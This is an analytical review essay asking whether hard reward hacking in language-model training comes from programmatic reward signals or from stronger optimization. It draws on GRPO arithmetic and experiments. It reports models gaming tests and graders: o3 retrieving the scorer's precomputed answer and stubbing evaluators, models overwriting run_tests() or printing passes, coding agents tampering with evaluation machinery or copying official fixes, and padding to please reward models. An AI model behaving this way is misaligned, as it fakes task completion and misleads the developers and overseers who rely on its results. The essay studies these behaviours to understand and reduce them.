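# Soft and hard reward gaming: does the difference come from the type of reward signal or from the strength of optimization?

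## The two explanations and why history cannot decide between them

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader, whatever its form, is the *reward signal*. Its score only approximates what the developers want, so researchers call it the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is a better measure of what the developers want, but they keep it out of training. When an answer scores high on the proxy but low on the gold reward, training still makes answers like it more likely. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, though "specification gaming" and "over-optimization" mean much the same thing.

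Reward gaming takes two forms. *Soft gaming* is a gradual shift toward features, such as length or a confident tone, that raise the score without a matching gain in quality. *Hard gaming* is a discrete act, such as altering the tests meant to check the work, that earns full or nearly full reward without completing the intended task. Complaints about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were mostly about soft gaming, but hard gaming became the main complaint with the reasoning models of 2025.

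Developers had made two changes in between. First, they had begun to train against programs, whereas before they had mostly trained against neural networks fitted to human preferences. Second, they had begun to train much harder. The *signal-type explanation* is that the first change caused hard gaming, because programs are inherently easier to exploit in one sharp move. The *optimization-strength explanation* is that the second change caused it, because recent training searches more widely and optimizes harder, and would find sharp exploits in any signal.

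### What the two kinds of gaming look like

Answer length is the standard case of soft gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, traces it to human raters, who find complex answers hard to judge and tend to prefer longer ones because length looks like thoroughness. A model trained to predict their ratings learns the same preference. Training against that model then makes answers increasingly long, with repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Each answer still addresses the question, and no single answer marks the point where the gaming began.

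The best-known early examples of hard gaming come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organization that tests frontier AI models. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write fast GPU code, and a scoring program would time the code and compare its output with a known correct answer. The scorer had already computed that answer, and o3's code searched the running program for it and returned it instead of doing the computation. The code also switched off the synchronization that the scorer needed to measure real running time, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. In another run, o3 redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true. In a third, it replaced the evaluator of a programming contest with a stub that always reported success.

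METR found such behavior in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR first guessed that this was because RE-Bench lets the model read the whole scoring function, but it also mentions harder tasks and different scaffolding as possible reasons. Rates now also differ widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 this share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

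Soft and hard are working labels for behaviors that differ by degree. They can be told apart by whether the behavior developed gradually over many updates or is simply present or absent in a given answer, how much it reduces true quality, and whether the model attempts the task at all. Padding develops gradually and reduces quality a little, but the model still attempts the task. With the fake GPU code, which is either present in an answer or not, the model doesn't attempt the task and all the true quality is lost.

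Many cases are harder to classify. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, quotes a haiku written for a grader that counts syllables and nature words. The poem begins with the word "tree" repeated five times, and is only loosely an attempt at a haiku. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens high scores. The signal here is a neural network, which should mean soft gaming, but the output is worthless and the models don't attempt the task.

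None of these marks refers to the signal, and none should, because defining hard gaming as tampering with tests would make the signal-type explanation true by definition. A learned reward model has no tests to tamper with. Unlike a unit test, it also usually returns a number with no fixed maximum, so "nearly full" reward for learned signals has to mean something like the top of the range that good honest answers reach.

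The same essay draws another distinction, which does not match the one between soft and hard gaming. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, reinforcement learning strengthens a behavior that scores well under the training reward but that the developers would have preferred not to strengthen. In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task set in the prompt. Identifying exploitation requires knowing how the model was trained, whereas task gaming can be seen in a single transcript. Flattery learned from a preference model is exploitation but not task gaming. Task gaming can also arise without exploitation. The essay cites experiments in which models began to game tasks after training with perfect outcome labels, or after training on documents about reward hacking. It also mentions a speculation that perfectly sound rewards might teach a persistence that leads to cheating.

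METR's o3 runs are task gaming. METR notes in a footnote to its post that o3 received no reward for its scores on the evaluations, and infers that it learned to cheat in training environments that were presumably similar. That is plausible, but the counterexamples in the essay mean it isn't necessarily true. This complicates the choice between the two explanations, because much of the most vivid evidence of hard gaming comes from evaluations, which don't show which reward signal was used in training or how strong the optimization was.

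### Reward signals and a single step of training

A *programmatic verifier* scores an output by a fixed rule, such as running unit tests or comparing a final answer with a reference. A learned signal comes from a neural network. This may be a *learned reward model*, trained on preference or correctness labels to predict how good an output is, or an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade outputs.

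*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually means training against a learned reward model. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit the reward model to those choices, and train the language model to score well on it. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check.

Standard RLHF also has a brake. Training maximizes

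average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where β sets how strong the brake is and KL is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over all possible outputs x. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically.

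An example with invented numbers shows which changes a KL penalty discourages most. Suppose the starting model opens 10% of its answers with a compliment, and training raises that to 60%. Counting only whether an answer opens with a compliment, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. Now suppose the starting model tampers with its tests once in a thousand attempts, and training raises that to 60% too. The divergence is about 3.5, more than four times as large. As Lambert notes, the penalty is heavy when the new model puts a lot of probability where the starting model put little, and this happens when training makes a rare exploit common. A big enough reward will still outweigh the penalty, but the penalty discourages such an exploit more than it discourages a change in style.

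How a score becomes a change in the model depends on the algorithm. A common one in reasoning training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which compares answers to the same prompt with one another. Take a coding problem and let the *policy*, meaning the model in training, write eight answers. Two pass the unit tests and earn 1; six fail and earn 0. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

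A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer −0.58. GRPO makes the tokens of passing answers more likely and those of failing answers less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. The formula does not include how an answer passed, so if one of the two passing answers solved the problem and the other overwrote the tests, both get +1.73.

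Suppose instead that the problem is too hard for the policy, and only the answer that overwrote the tests passes. The mean drops to 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and that answer's advantage rises to +2.65. So an exploit is reinforced more strongly when it is the only success on a hard problem than when it appears among honest successes. But training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never samples, and if all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

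With a learned reward model, the same step might give the eight answers scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and so on up to 2.7, with longer answers scoring higher. The longest then gets +1.53, the shortest gets −1.53, and the rest fall at even intervals between them. No answer is extreme, but the update from the whole group favors length, and the next group's update will too.

This arithmetic gives some support to both explanations. It favors the signal-type view because training can raise a graded score in small steps, while a pass-or-fail score gives no reward until an answer passes, whether legitimately or through an exploit. It also favors the optimization-strength view, because the exploit has to appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. If it appears in one sample in a thousand, about one in every 125 groups of eight will contain it, so it may rarely appear in a short run but will appear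 many times in a long one.

### What each explanation predicts

The signal-type explanation makes two predictions that an experiment could refute. First, replacing a learned reward model with a program should make hard gaming more common, even if the starting model, the tasks, the number of updates, the KL penalty and the number of samples per prompt stay the same. Second, optimizing harder against the learned reward model should mostly produce more soft gaming.

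If optimization strength explains the difference instead, then training for longer, weakening the KL penalty or drawing more samples per prompt should make hard gaming more common even when the signal stays the same. This should happen whether the signal is learned or computed by a program, and a lightly trained model should show little hard gaming under either.

| Signal | Optimization | Signal-type explanation predicts | Optimization-strength explanation predicts |
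|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Weak | Soft gaming | Soft gaming |
| Learned | Strong | More soft gaming; hard gaming stays rare | Hard gaming appears |
| Programmatic | Weak | Hard gaming appears wherever the check has a loophole | Hard gaming stays rare |
| Programmatic | Strong | Hard gaming | Hard gaming |

The two explanations predict the same result for a learned signal under weak optimization and for a program under strong optimization. They predict different results for the other two combinations, so only evidence from those can distinguish between them.

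A third explanation is also possible. Hard gaming might require both a signal with a loophole that gives full reward and enough optimization to find it. In that case it would appear only under strong optimization against a reward computed by a program, and neither a model trained lightly on unit tests nor one trained heavily on preferences would show it.

"Stronger optimization" can also mean several things, including more updates, a weaker KL penalty, more samples per prompt and looser clipping. These needn't have the same effect. For example, extra samples help training find a rare exploit, while a weaker KL penalty does less to discourage the model from keeping it.

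### Why the record confounds them

Past training has mostly combined reward type and optimization strength in two ways. Early RLHF paired learned reward models with KL penalties and fairly short runs, and soft gaming followed. Reasoning training paired programmatic rewards with long runs and weaker constraints, and hard gaming followed. Both explanations predict this pattern, and so does a third possibility, that hard gaming requires both a programmatic reward and strong optimization.

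*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty from GRPO on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference and −1 if it doesn't. (GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so this yields the same advantages as 1 and 0.) A DAPO model therefore differs from an older RLHF model in both the type of reward and the limit on optimization.

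*DAPO* uses a rule-based reward and drops the KL penalty, but it also loosens the clipping rule to help rare tokens. Under the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it is clipped, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 to encourage exploration. It samples sixteen answers to each of 512 prompts, over 8,000 answers per round, and makes sixteen gradient updates on them before sampling again. The ablation starts from plain GRPO at 30 points on a mathematics competition and adds techniques one by one until it reaches 50. These results don't help separate the effects of the changes on gaming, because they measure only accuracy and include no separate result for the rule-based reward or the missing KL penalty.

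*DAPO* uses a rule to score answers because reward models are prone to reward hacking. This reasoning conflicts with the idea that programs are inherently more exploitable than reward models, but both could be right about different programs. *DAPO* trained on math problems that its developers had rewritten so that every answer was an integer, and a check that compares two integers gives a model much less to exploit than a test suite in a folder it can edit.

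Other reasoning models besides DAPO were also trained without a KL penalty. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1, and explains the trend by two developments: runs grew longer, and the reward function "became less prone to over-optimization." The second matters more here. Developers dropped the penalty partly because they had changed the signal. They trusted a program more than a reward model, so they let training optimize harder against it. If that is right, the choice of signal was itself a cause of stronger optimization, and collecting more historical runs won't separate the effects of the two.

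Other things changed at the same time. According to Lambert, RLVR can make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, and GRPO often draws far more samples per prompt than RLHF did. Starting models also improved, and Lambert cites several sources for the view that reasoning training only became workable with the leading models of about 2024 onward. Models gained tools too. A chatbot that can only write text cannot patch a grader, however hard it is trained. Some of the apparent effect of signal type or optimization strength may therefore come from differences in what the models were able to do.

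### Two readings of the same history

Careful observers can read this record either way. *OpenAI's o3* (2025), a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, offers a reading in which the signal matters most. It sorts over-optimization into three eras. In the era of control, when reinforcement learning trained simulated robots and game players, over-optimization happened because environments were brittle and tasks unrealistic. In the RLHF era it happened because the reward functions were bad. In the RLVR era it makes models "super effective and even weirder." Each era has its own source of reward and its own style of failure. Lambert's textbook similarly calls over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is "soft," meaning a learned model.

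The details of the newsletter piece fit a pure signal-type explanation less well. It defines over-optimization as what happens when the optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from, so the cause could be a strong optimizer or a weak signal. Its example of failed RLHF is a model that repeats random tokens and gibberish, which is much more severe than mild drift. Its account of o3's training signals is speculative. It suggests that OpenAI may have used LLM judges or other soft graders in high volume alongside checks on math and code, and that o3 reported actions it had never taken because training had sometimes counted a fake tool call as a real one. If those guesses are right, o3, the model that made hard gaming famous, was not trained only against programs.

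Wang and colleagues emphasize optimization pressure. They arrange reward hacking in a hierarchy of four levels. *Feature-level* exploitation amplifies surface traits such as length and flattery. *Representation-level* exploitation takes shortcuts that skip the real work, such as attaching a made-up chain of reasoning to a guessed answer. *Evaluator-level* exploitation manipulates the judge, and *environment-level* exploitation tampers with the tests, logs or tools used to run the evaluation. As optimization pressure rises, models move on to exploiting the evaluator and then the environment. They call environment-level exploitation the absolute limit of that process, and hold that the core instability does not lie in the specific source of reward. On this reading, soft and hard gaming are early and late stages of the same process.

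This taxonomy is useful, but as evidence about causes it has the same flaw as the record it summarizes. The signal and the setting change from one level to the next, along with the optimization pressure. The survey's own table gives each level a typical setting: preference tuning for features, RLVR and reasoning for representations, learned reward models and LLM judges for evaluators, and coding agents with tools for the environment. Nobody followed a single model through these levels while keeping the signal fixed. In places, the survey also attributes the escalation to growing capability, which is distinct from both the type of signal and the optimization pressure.

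Evaluator-level exploitation is the part of the hierarchy most relevant to the dispute, because it puts a learned signal under strong optimization, one of the two combinations on which the explanations disagree. Wang and colleagues expect policies at this level to attack judges with injected instructions and tailored formatting. METR likewise expected analogues of o3's behavior in any reinforcement learning setting, with training aimed at convincing the judge. Heavy training against a judge could produce exploits as clear-cut as patching the grader, which would contradict the main prediction of the signal-type explanation, or only more padding and flattery, which would contradict that of the optimization-strength explanation.

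## How the design of a programmatic check shapes the gaming it invites

The best case for the signal-type explanation rests on three properties of programmatic checks. They repeat their mistakes, so a test suite that accepts a wrong answer once will accept it every time. They often give full reward or none, so an exploit that passes gets as much reward as a perfect solution. And a check that has to run the model's code may run it in the same environment as the grader, where the code can change the grader.

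A programmatic check can repeat its mistakes, give all-or-nothing reward, and be overwritten by the model's code. Only the last is specific to programs, because the model's code can't overwrite a reward model on a separate server. A frozen reward model also repeats its mistakes, since it always gives the same text the same score. An LLM judge can answer only yes or no, and a program can give partial credit for each test passed. So if repetition or all-or-nothing reward caused hard gaming, learned signals with the same features should cause it too.

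### Errors that repeat

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues found that random and repeated grading errors affect training very differently. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly, and deliberately added errors to the grader. When the grader flipped some verdicts at random, training slowed down but reached about the same accuracy. Random errors don't favor any behavior, so the model has nothing to learn from them. When the grader instead accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50. Accuracy then stopped improving, because a near miss earned the same reward as a correct answer.

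In another version, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum properly, so accuracy leveled off below its normal peak. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model already showed the behavior associated with the word, and to whether such answers were more or less accurate than average. The grader's initial error rate was a much weaker predictor. Making the grader stricter, by having it accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer instead of both, made the results worse.

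The "python" run is hard gaming, since the models earned full reward without doing the sum or needing access to the grader. But few developers would write a program that rewards an arbitrary word. Egashira and colleagues chose this flaw because earlier work had found that a single token can fool an LLM judge, so their program copied a weakness of learned signals.

Real test suites have more ordinary flaws. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured their effect with a preregistered experiment, in which the main analyses were fixed before Zhang saw the data. It uses MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, few enough that many wrong programs pass. A later project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of these exercises for 400 steps with five random seeds, using GRPO without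 a KL penalty. The experiment's two arms differed only in whether the model was rewarded for passing the original tests or the extra ones.

On exercises that neither arm had trained on, the arm with the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count the weak tests as harmless if they lowered the score by no more than 1.5 points, and the interval is well inside that margin. At this scale, then, the weak tests did little harm to the model's capabilities.

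They did, however, pay for a lot of wrong code. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit predicted where wrong programs would later collect reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the exercises it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed the extra tests, against 2.1% on the others. Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because those tests contain mistakes too. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 such answers and concluded that 47.57% were truly wrong. (The figure began at 68.84% and fell as the audit found more correct programs that the extra tests had rejected unfairly.)

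If the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests, the share of rewarded answers that failed the extra tests should have grown. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the experiment could have missed a slow rise in one of them.

Other evidence also suggests that the tests were selecting errors the model already made, rather than training teaching it new ones. If the model had learned an exploit, it would probably repeat the same trick, but all 55 programs in the largest persistent group of wrong answers were different. A learned exploit should also be rare before training. Yet among the untrained models' programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones, Zhang found most of the typical wrong outputs, and they were at least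 as common as after training. The model did have chances to learn exploits, because in 11.9% of the groups where at least one answer passed, every passing answer failed the extra tests, so GRPO gave all of its positive advantage to those answers.

A result by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, helps explain why the share stayed flat. Divide the model's answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the check accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that group more likely, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Under idealized training, that share grows exactly when

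(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q and with the difference between accepted errors and correct answers.

A program with a bug in some rare case looks much like a correct one, so s_H and s_G nearly coincide, both terms are close to zero, and the share barely moves. An answer that replaces the tests looks nothing like a correct program, so the second term can become large once such answers make up a substantial share of the successes. The push toward more of them then grows with their share. Moya and colleagues assume exact gradients and a check that never rejects a correct answer, so the formula explains a tendency but can't predict the outcome of a particular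 GRPO run.

In most of Zhang's wrong programs, the model tried to solve the exercise and made a mistake, which isn't hard gaming. The original tests made the same errors on every attempt and gave either full reward or none, yet no hard gaming developed. Those two properties were not enough to produce it, at least with the small models, short exercises and short runs to which Zhang limits the claim.

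### A grader that the model can overwrite

A *coverage gap* is a case that the tests fail to check. *Write access* is a different defect, in which the model's output can change the tests. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda describe an environment they built with this defect. The model, Qwen3-4B, solves medium and hard programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, and a function called run_tests() checks each solution. If the solution defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the grader's. Developers could easily make this mistake by loading the tests before running the model's code. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

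Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack the tests in only 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per training step, that is about one attempt every four steps. Yet the model found the loophole in every run, and within about 80 to 100 steps hacked answers outnumbered correct ones. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers on new problems passed only the tests it had written itself. Another 14% were correct but still replaced the tests. In a control that was identical except that it had no loophole, the hacking rate stayed at about zero.

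Some replacement functions printed the results without checking them, some returned immediately, and some checked a few cases with hard-coded answers. The model also replaced the function when the evaluation gave it other names, so it had learned more than to write the words "run_tests". In some runs, the share of correct answers with a needless replacement later fell and the share of pure hacks rose, which suggests that the model was unlearning how to solve the problems. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt explained that run_tests() raises an error if a solution fails, the hacking rate was only about 21%, though this was a single run.

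A workshop version of the work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a medical chat environment in which the same model earns part of its reward for being sycophantic. The model therefore has opportunities for both soft and hard gaming, but the paper compares remedies across the two environments rather than the two kinds of gaming.

Write access doesn't guarantee hacking. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave it to two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on similar LeetCode problems. From the first step, the models tried to rewrite the tests in many of their answers, but mostly failed because the new tests contained real checks that their solutions couldn't pass. After about ten steps they went back to solving problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that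 could never fail, and this tactic soon dominated training.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions brought so little reward, so they varied how much reward these brought. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. This fits the way GRPO works, since it reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group. The same defect in a checking program can therefore lead to hard gaming or to none, depending on how difficult the problems are for the model.

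One likely reason overwriting spread when Zhang's false positives didn't is that it is reusable. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise won't help with the next, so rewarding it teaches the model nothing general. A replacement for run_tests() works on every problem, and every success reinforces the same few lines of code. But the experiments also differed in their models and problem difficulty. A direct test would give one model the same problems in two runs, one with a gap in test coverage and the other with write access.

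EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, offers some indirect support in *Investigating reward hacking*. It assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. EleutherAI expected reinforcement learning to produce hacking quickly, but Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. That wasn't necessary in Wong and colleagues' environment, where the same exploit worked on every problem. Many of the apparent hacks in EleutherAI's runs were honest attempts whose bugs the thin tests missed, as in Zhang's experiment.

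### Reusable loopholes without access to the grader

Some loopholes work on every problem even when the model can't touch the grader. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) mentions checks that run only the tests the model can see, or that treat whatever a program prints as evidence that the program is correct. Ray recommends attacking a verifier with deliberately faulty answers before training with it.

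In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues watched a model find a loophole of this kind during training. The model reads a description of several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The simplest check is to run the rule and see whether it labels each train correctly. But a bare list (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on) also gets full marks on every puzzle, even though it contains no rule.

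A second program closes the loophole by renaming all the trains and cars, leaving their colors and other attributes unchanged, and running the model's answer again. A real rule still works because the red cars are still red, but the list fails because there is no longer a train 0.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps each, changing only which of the two checks supplied the reward. Under the simple check, both scores rose together until about step 250. The simple score then kept climbing while the stricter one leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. Under the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero. An exploit that raised both scores wouldn't show up in this comparison, but listing labels clearly depended on the simple check.

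This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the signal, and it supports only part of the signal-type explanation. It shows that the choice of signal can decide whether hard gaming appears when the amount of training is the same. But both signals were programs, and one prevented the exploit that the other encouraged, which is evidence against the view that programs are inherently easier to exploit.

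Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 of these puzzles, and the amount of training seemed to matter here too. Olmo-3-32B never listed labels, although it was trained with verifiable rewards. Olmo-3.1-32B, which had the same setup but longer reinforcement learning, listed them 13 times. GPT-5-mini never listed labels at its lowest reasoning effort but did so more than 80 times at its highest. The older GPT-4 models never did, and neither did the Ministral reasoning models, which Helff and colleagues classify as having had judge-based reinforcement learning but no verifiable rewards. These comparisons are less reliable than the training experiment because the models differ in many ways and the GPT models' training methods are presumed.

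### Soft gaming of a program

The exploits so far have been discrete, but programmatic checks can also produce soft gaming, as Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues found in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). They trained a language model to explain the decisions of an access-control policy, which allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's authorization level. The model has to name the features that caused each decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can check them all and compute exactly which features settle a given case. This program, the *oracle*, provides the gold reward for every answer, which researchers can rarely measure so precisely.

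The true reward combines precision (the share of the named features that matter) with recall (the share of the necessary features that the answer names). It also subtracts small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of flawed verifier by altering one part of this calculation in each, and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The true reward started at 0.731 in every run.

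| Verifier used in training | What is wrong with it | Final true reward (one figure per run) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the named features settle the decision, but ignores superfluous ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Counts necessary features, but ignores superfluous ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
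| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | A language model reads off the named features | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its answers with features. The number of features named per answer rose from about 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One late answer named eight features, though only three decided the case. On held-out cases in the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The answers did not get longer in words, so a developer who watched only length would have missed the padding.

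This is soft gaming, and it closely resembles the padding that reward models encourage, even though the signal came from a deterministic program. The program gave graded scores and did not penalize saying too much, which is also the usual weakness of a reward model that prefers long answers.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes by auditing the verifiers before training. Their main measure is *selection error*, the probability that a verifier ranks the worse of two answers higher, with a tie counting as half an error. Suppose exactly three features decide a case. An answer that names two of them and nothing else has perfect precision and a recall of two thirds, for a combined score of 0.8. An answer that names all three plus five irrelevant features has perfect recall but a precision of three eighths, for a combined score of about 0.55. The sufficiency verifier gives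 the padded answer full marks and ranks it above the better one, which is a selection error. Over the whole audit, this verifier's selection error was 0.208.

Their second measure is whether a verifier is *optimistic*, meaning that on average it scores answers above their true reward. An optimistic verifier with a high selection error pays for bad answers, and training moves toward them. A pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good answers, which wastes training but gives the model less to exploit. In the original experiments the damage roughly followed

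damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a usable signal

where β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. A step has a usable signal if the answers in a group get different scores. The outcome-only verifier rarely met this condition. Almost every answer stated the right decision and earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing. All-or-nothing pay led here to stalled training and not to a sharp exploit.

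The size of these effects didn't hold up when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software, models and settings. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm than pessimistic ones for the same selection error, so the direction of the effect is better established than the formula's constants.

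The LLM judge, the only learned signal in the experiment, did no measurable harm. Training with it ended at a true reward of 0.865, against an average of 0.871 for the exact verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the judge to lead to hacking, because at the start of training it scored answers at 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. The audit predicted this result better, since it had found that the judge had a selection error of only 0.090 and scored answers slightly too low overall.

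The judge was also limited to identifying which features an answer named, while the original formula, with its penalty for superfluous features, still calculated the score. A judge that had to rate the quality of explanations would have had much more room for error. A single run of 150 steps is weak evidence about learned judges in general, but it does suggest that a learned component can be safer than a fully programmatic check if that check rewards the wrong thing.

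### Tests and judges at one developer

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of programs and learned judges in large-scale training. The team, which develops Alibaba's models, trained coding agents to fix bugs in real software projects, with test suites as the reward. It also trained models to build web pages, using LLM judges because it had no adequate tests.

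Under the tests, the agents' behavior looked like hard gaming. An automated review found that they tampered with the evaluation machinery in 8.25% of runs, tampered with the tests' expected results in 3.69%, and retrieved the solution itself, for example from the original fix online, in 4.32%. The Qwen Team had already made the environments harder to exploit by deleting later changes from the projects' histories and cutting off network access where a task didn't need it. Perhaps as a result, tampering no longer seemed to help agents pass. Runs that tampered with the evaluation machinery passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs and 72% for runs that retrieved a solution. These are only correlations. An agent may tamper because it is stuck, in which case it would probably have failed anyway.

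Training without further safeguards made the problem worse, since the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts. The Qwen Team then added a monitor that reads the agent's whole sequence of actions and penalizes suspicious ones. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56% of runs, and passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

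When judges scored the source code and screenshots of the model's web pages, the model learned to write longer and longer styling and scripting code, which raised its score. The Qwen Team calls these judges static because they never use the page. It then built an interactive judge, in which software clicks through the page in a real browser and a language model scores the recordings. With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

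The Qwen Team's results match what the signal-type explanation predicts, but the two settings differed in more than the type of signal. Working with recent models and methods, the team got tampering and retrieval when programs graded the work and padding when learned judges did. The agents that fixed bugs could run commands, edit files, search a project's history and sometimes use the internet, whereas the web-page task offered no test files to edit and no published fix to copy. A model doing the web-page task could hardly have shown the same hard gaming, whatever had graded its work. The team also didn't match the amount of training across the two settings.

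An agent that retrieves and copies the official fix produces correct code, so a human reviewer or a learned reward model that saw only the code would accept it, just as tests do. Evidence about how the agent had worked revealed the shortcut. In the web-page results, padding likewise stopped helping when the judge could see the page in use, although the final score still came from a language model. In both settings, the Qwen Team reduced gaming by changing what the grader could observe, without switching between programs and learned models.

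The support for the signal-type explanation is therefore limited. The most tightly controlled experiments, by Zhang and by Helff and colleagues, compare one program with another, so they can show that the design of a check matters but not that programs are worse than learned signals. Egashira and colleagues cite some evidence for the opposite, from work on mathematics in which model-based verifiers were easier to hack than rule-based ones. The best remaining argument for the explanation is write access, which programs that execute a model's code can give the model and separately hosted reward models usually don't. But write access depends on where the tests run, so developers can remove it and keep the program. When Wong and colleagues did this as a control, they saw almost no hacking.

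## What changes when only the amount of optimization changes

Helff and colleagues fixed the amount of training and changed the check. A test of the optimization-strength explanation has to keep the signal the same and train harder against it. This is difficult to do cleanly because "harder" can mean at least five things, and recent training recipes have increased all of them together.

### Five ways to optimize harder

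The five are the distance the model moves from its starting point, the number of updates, the number of samples, a weaker KL penalty, and the capability of the policy. They don't always change together. With a heavy KL penalty, a model can go through thousands of updates and stay close to its starting point. *Best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, optimizes against the reward signal without updating the model. A more capable model can write elaborate exploits that a weaker one never would, so the same number of samples can include a wider range of exploits, although capability isn't optimization in the ordinary sense.

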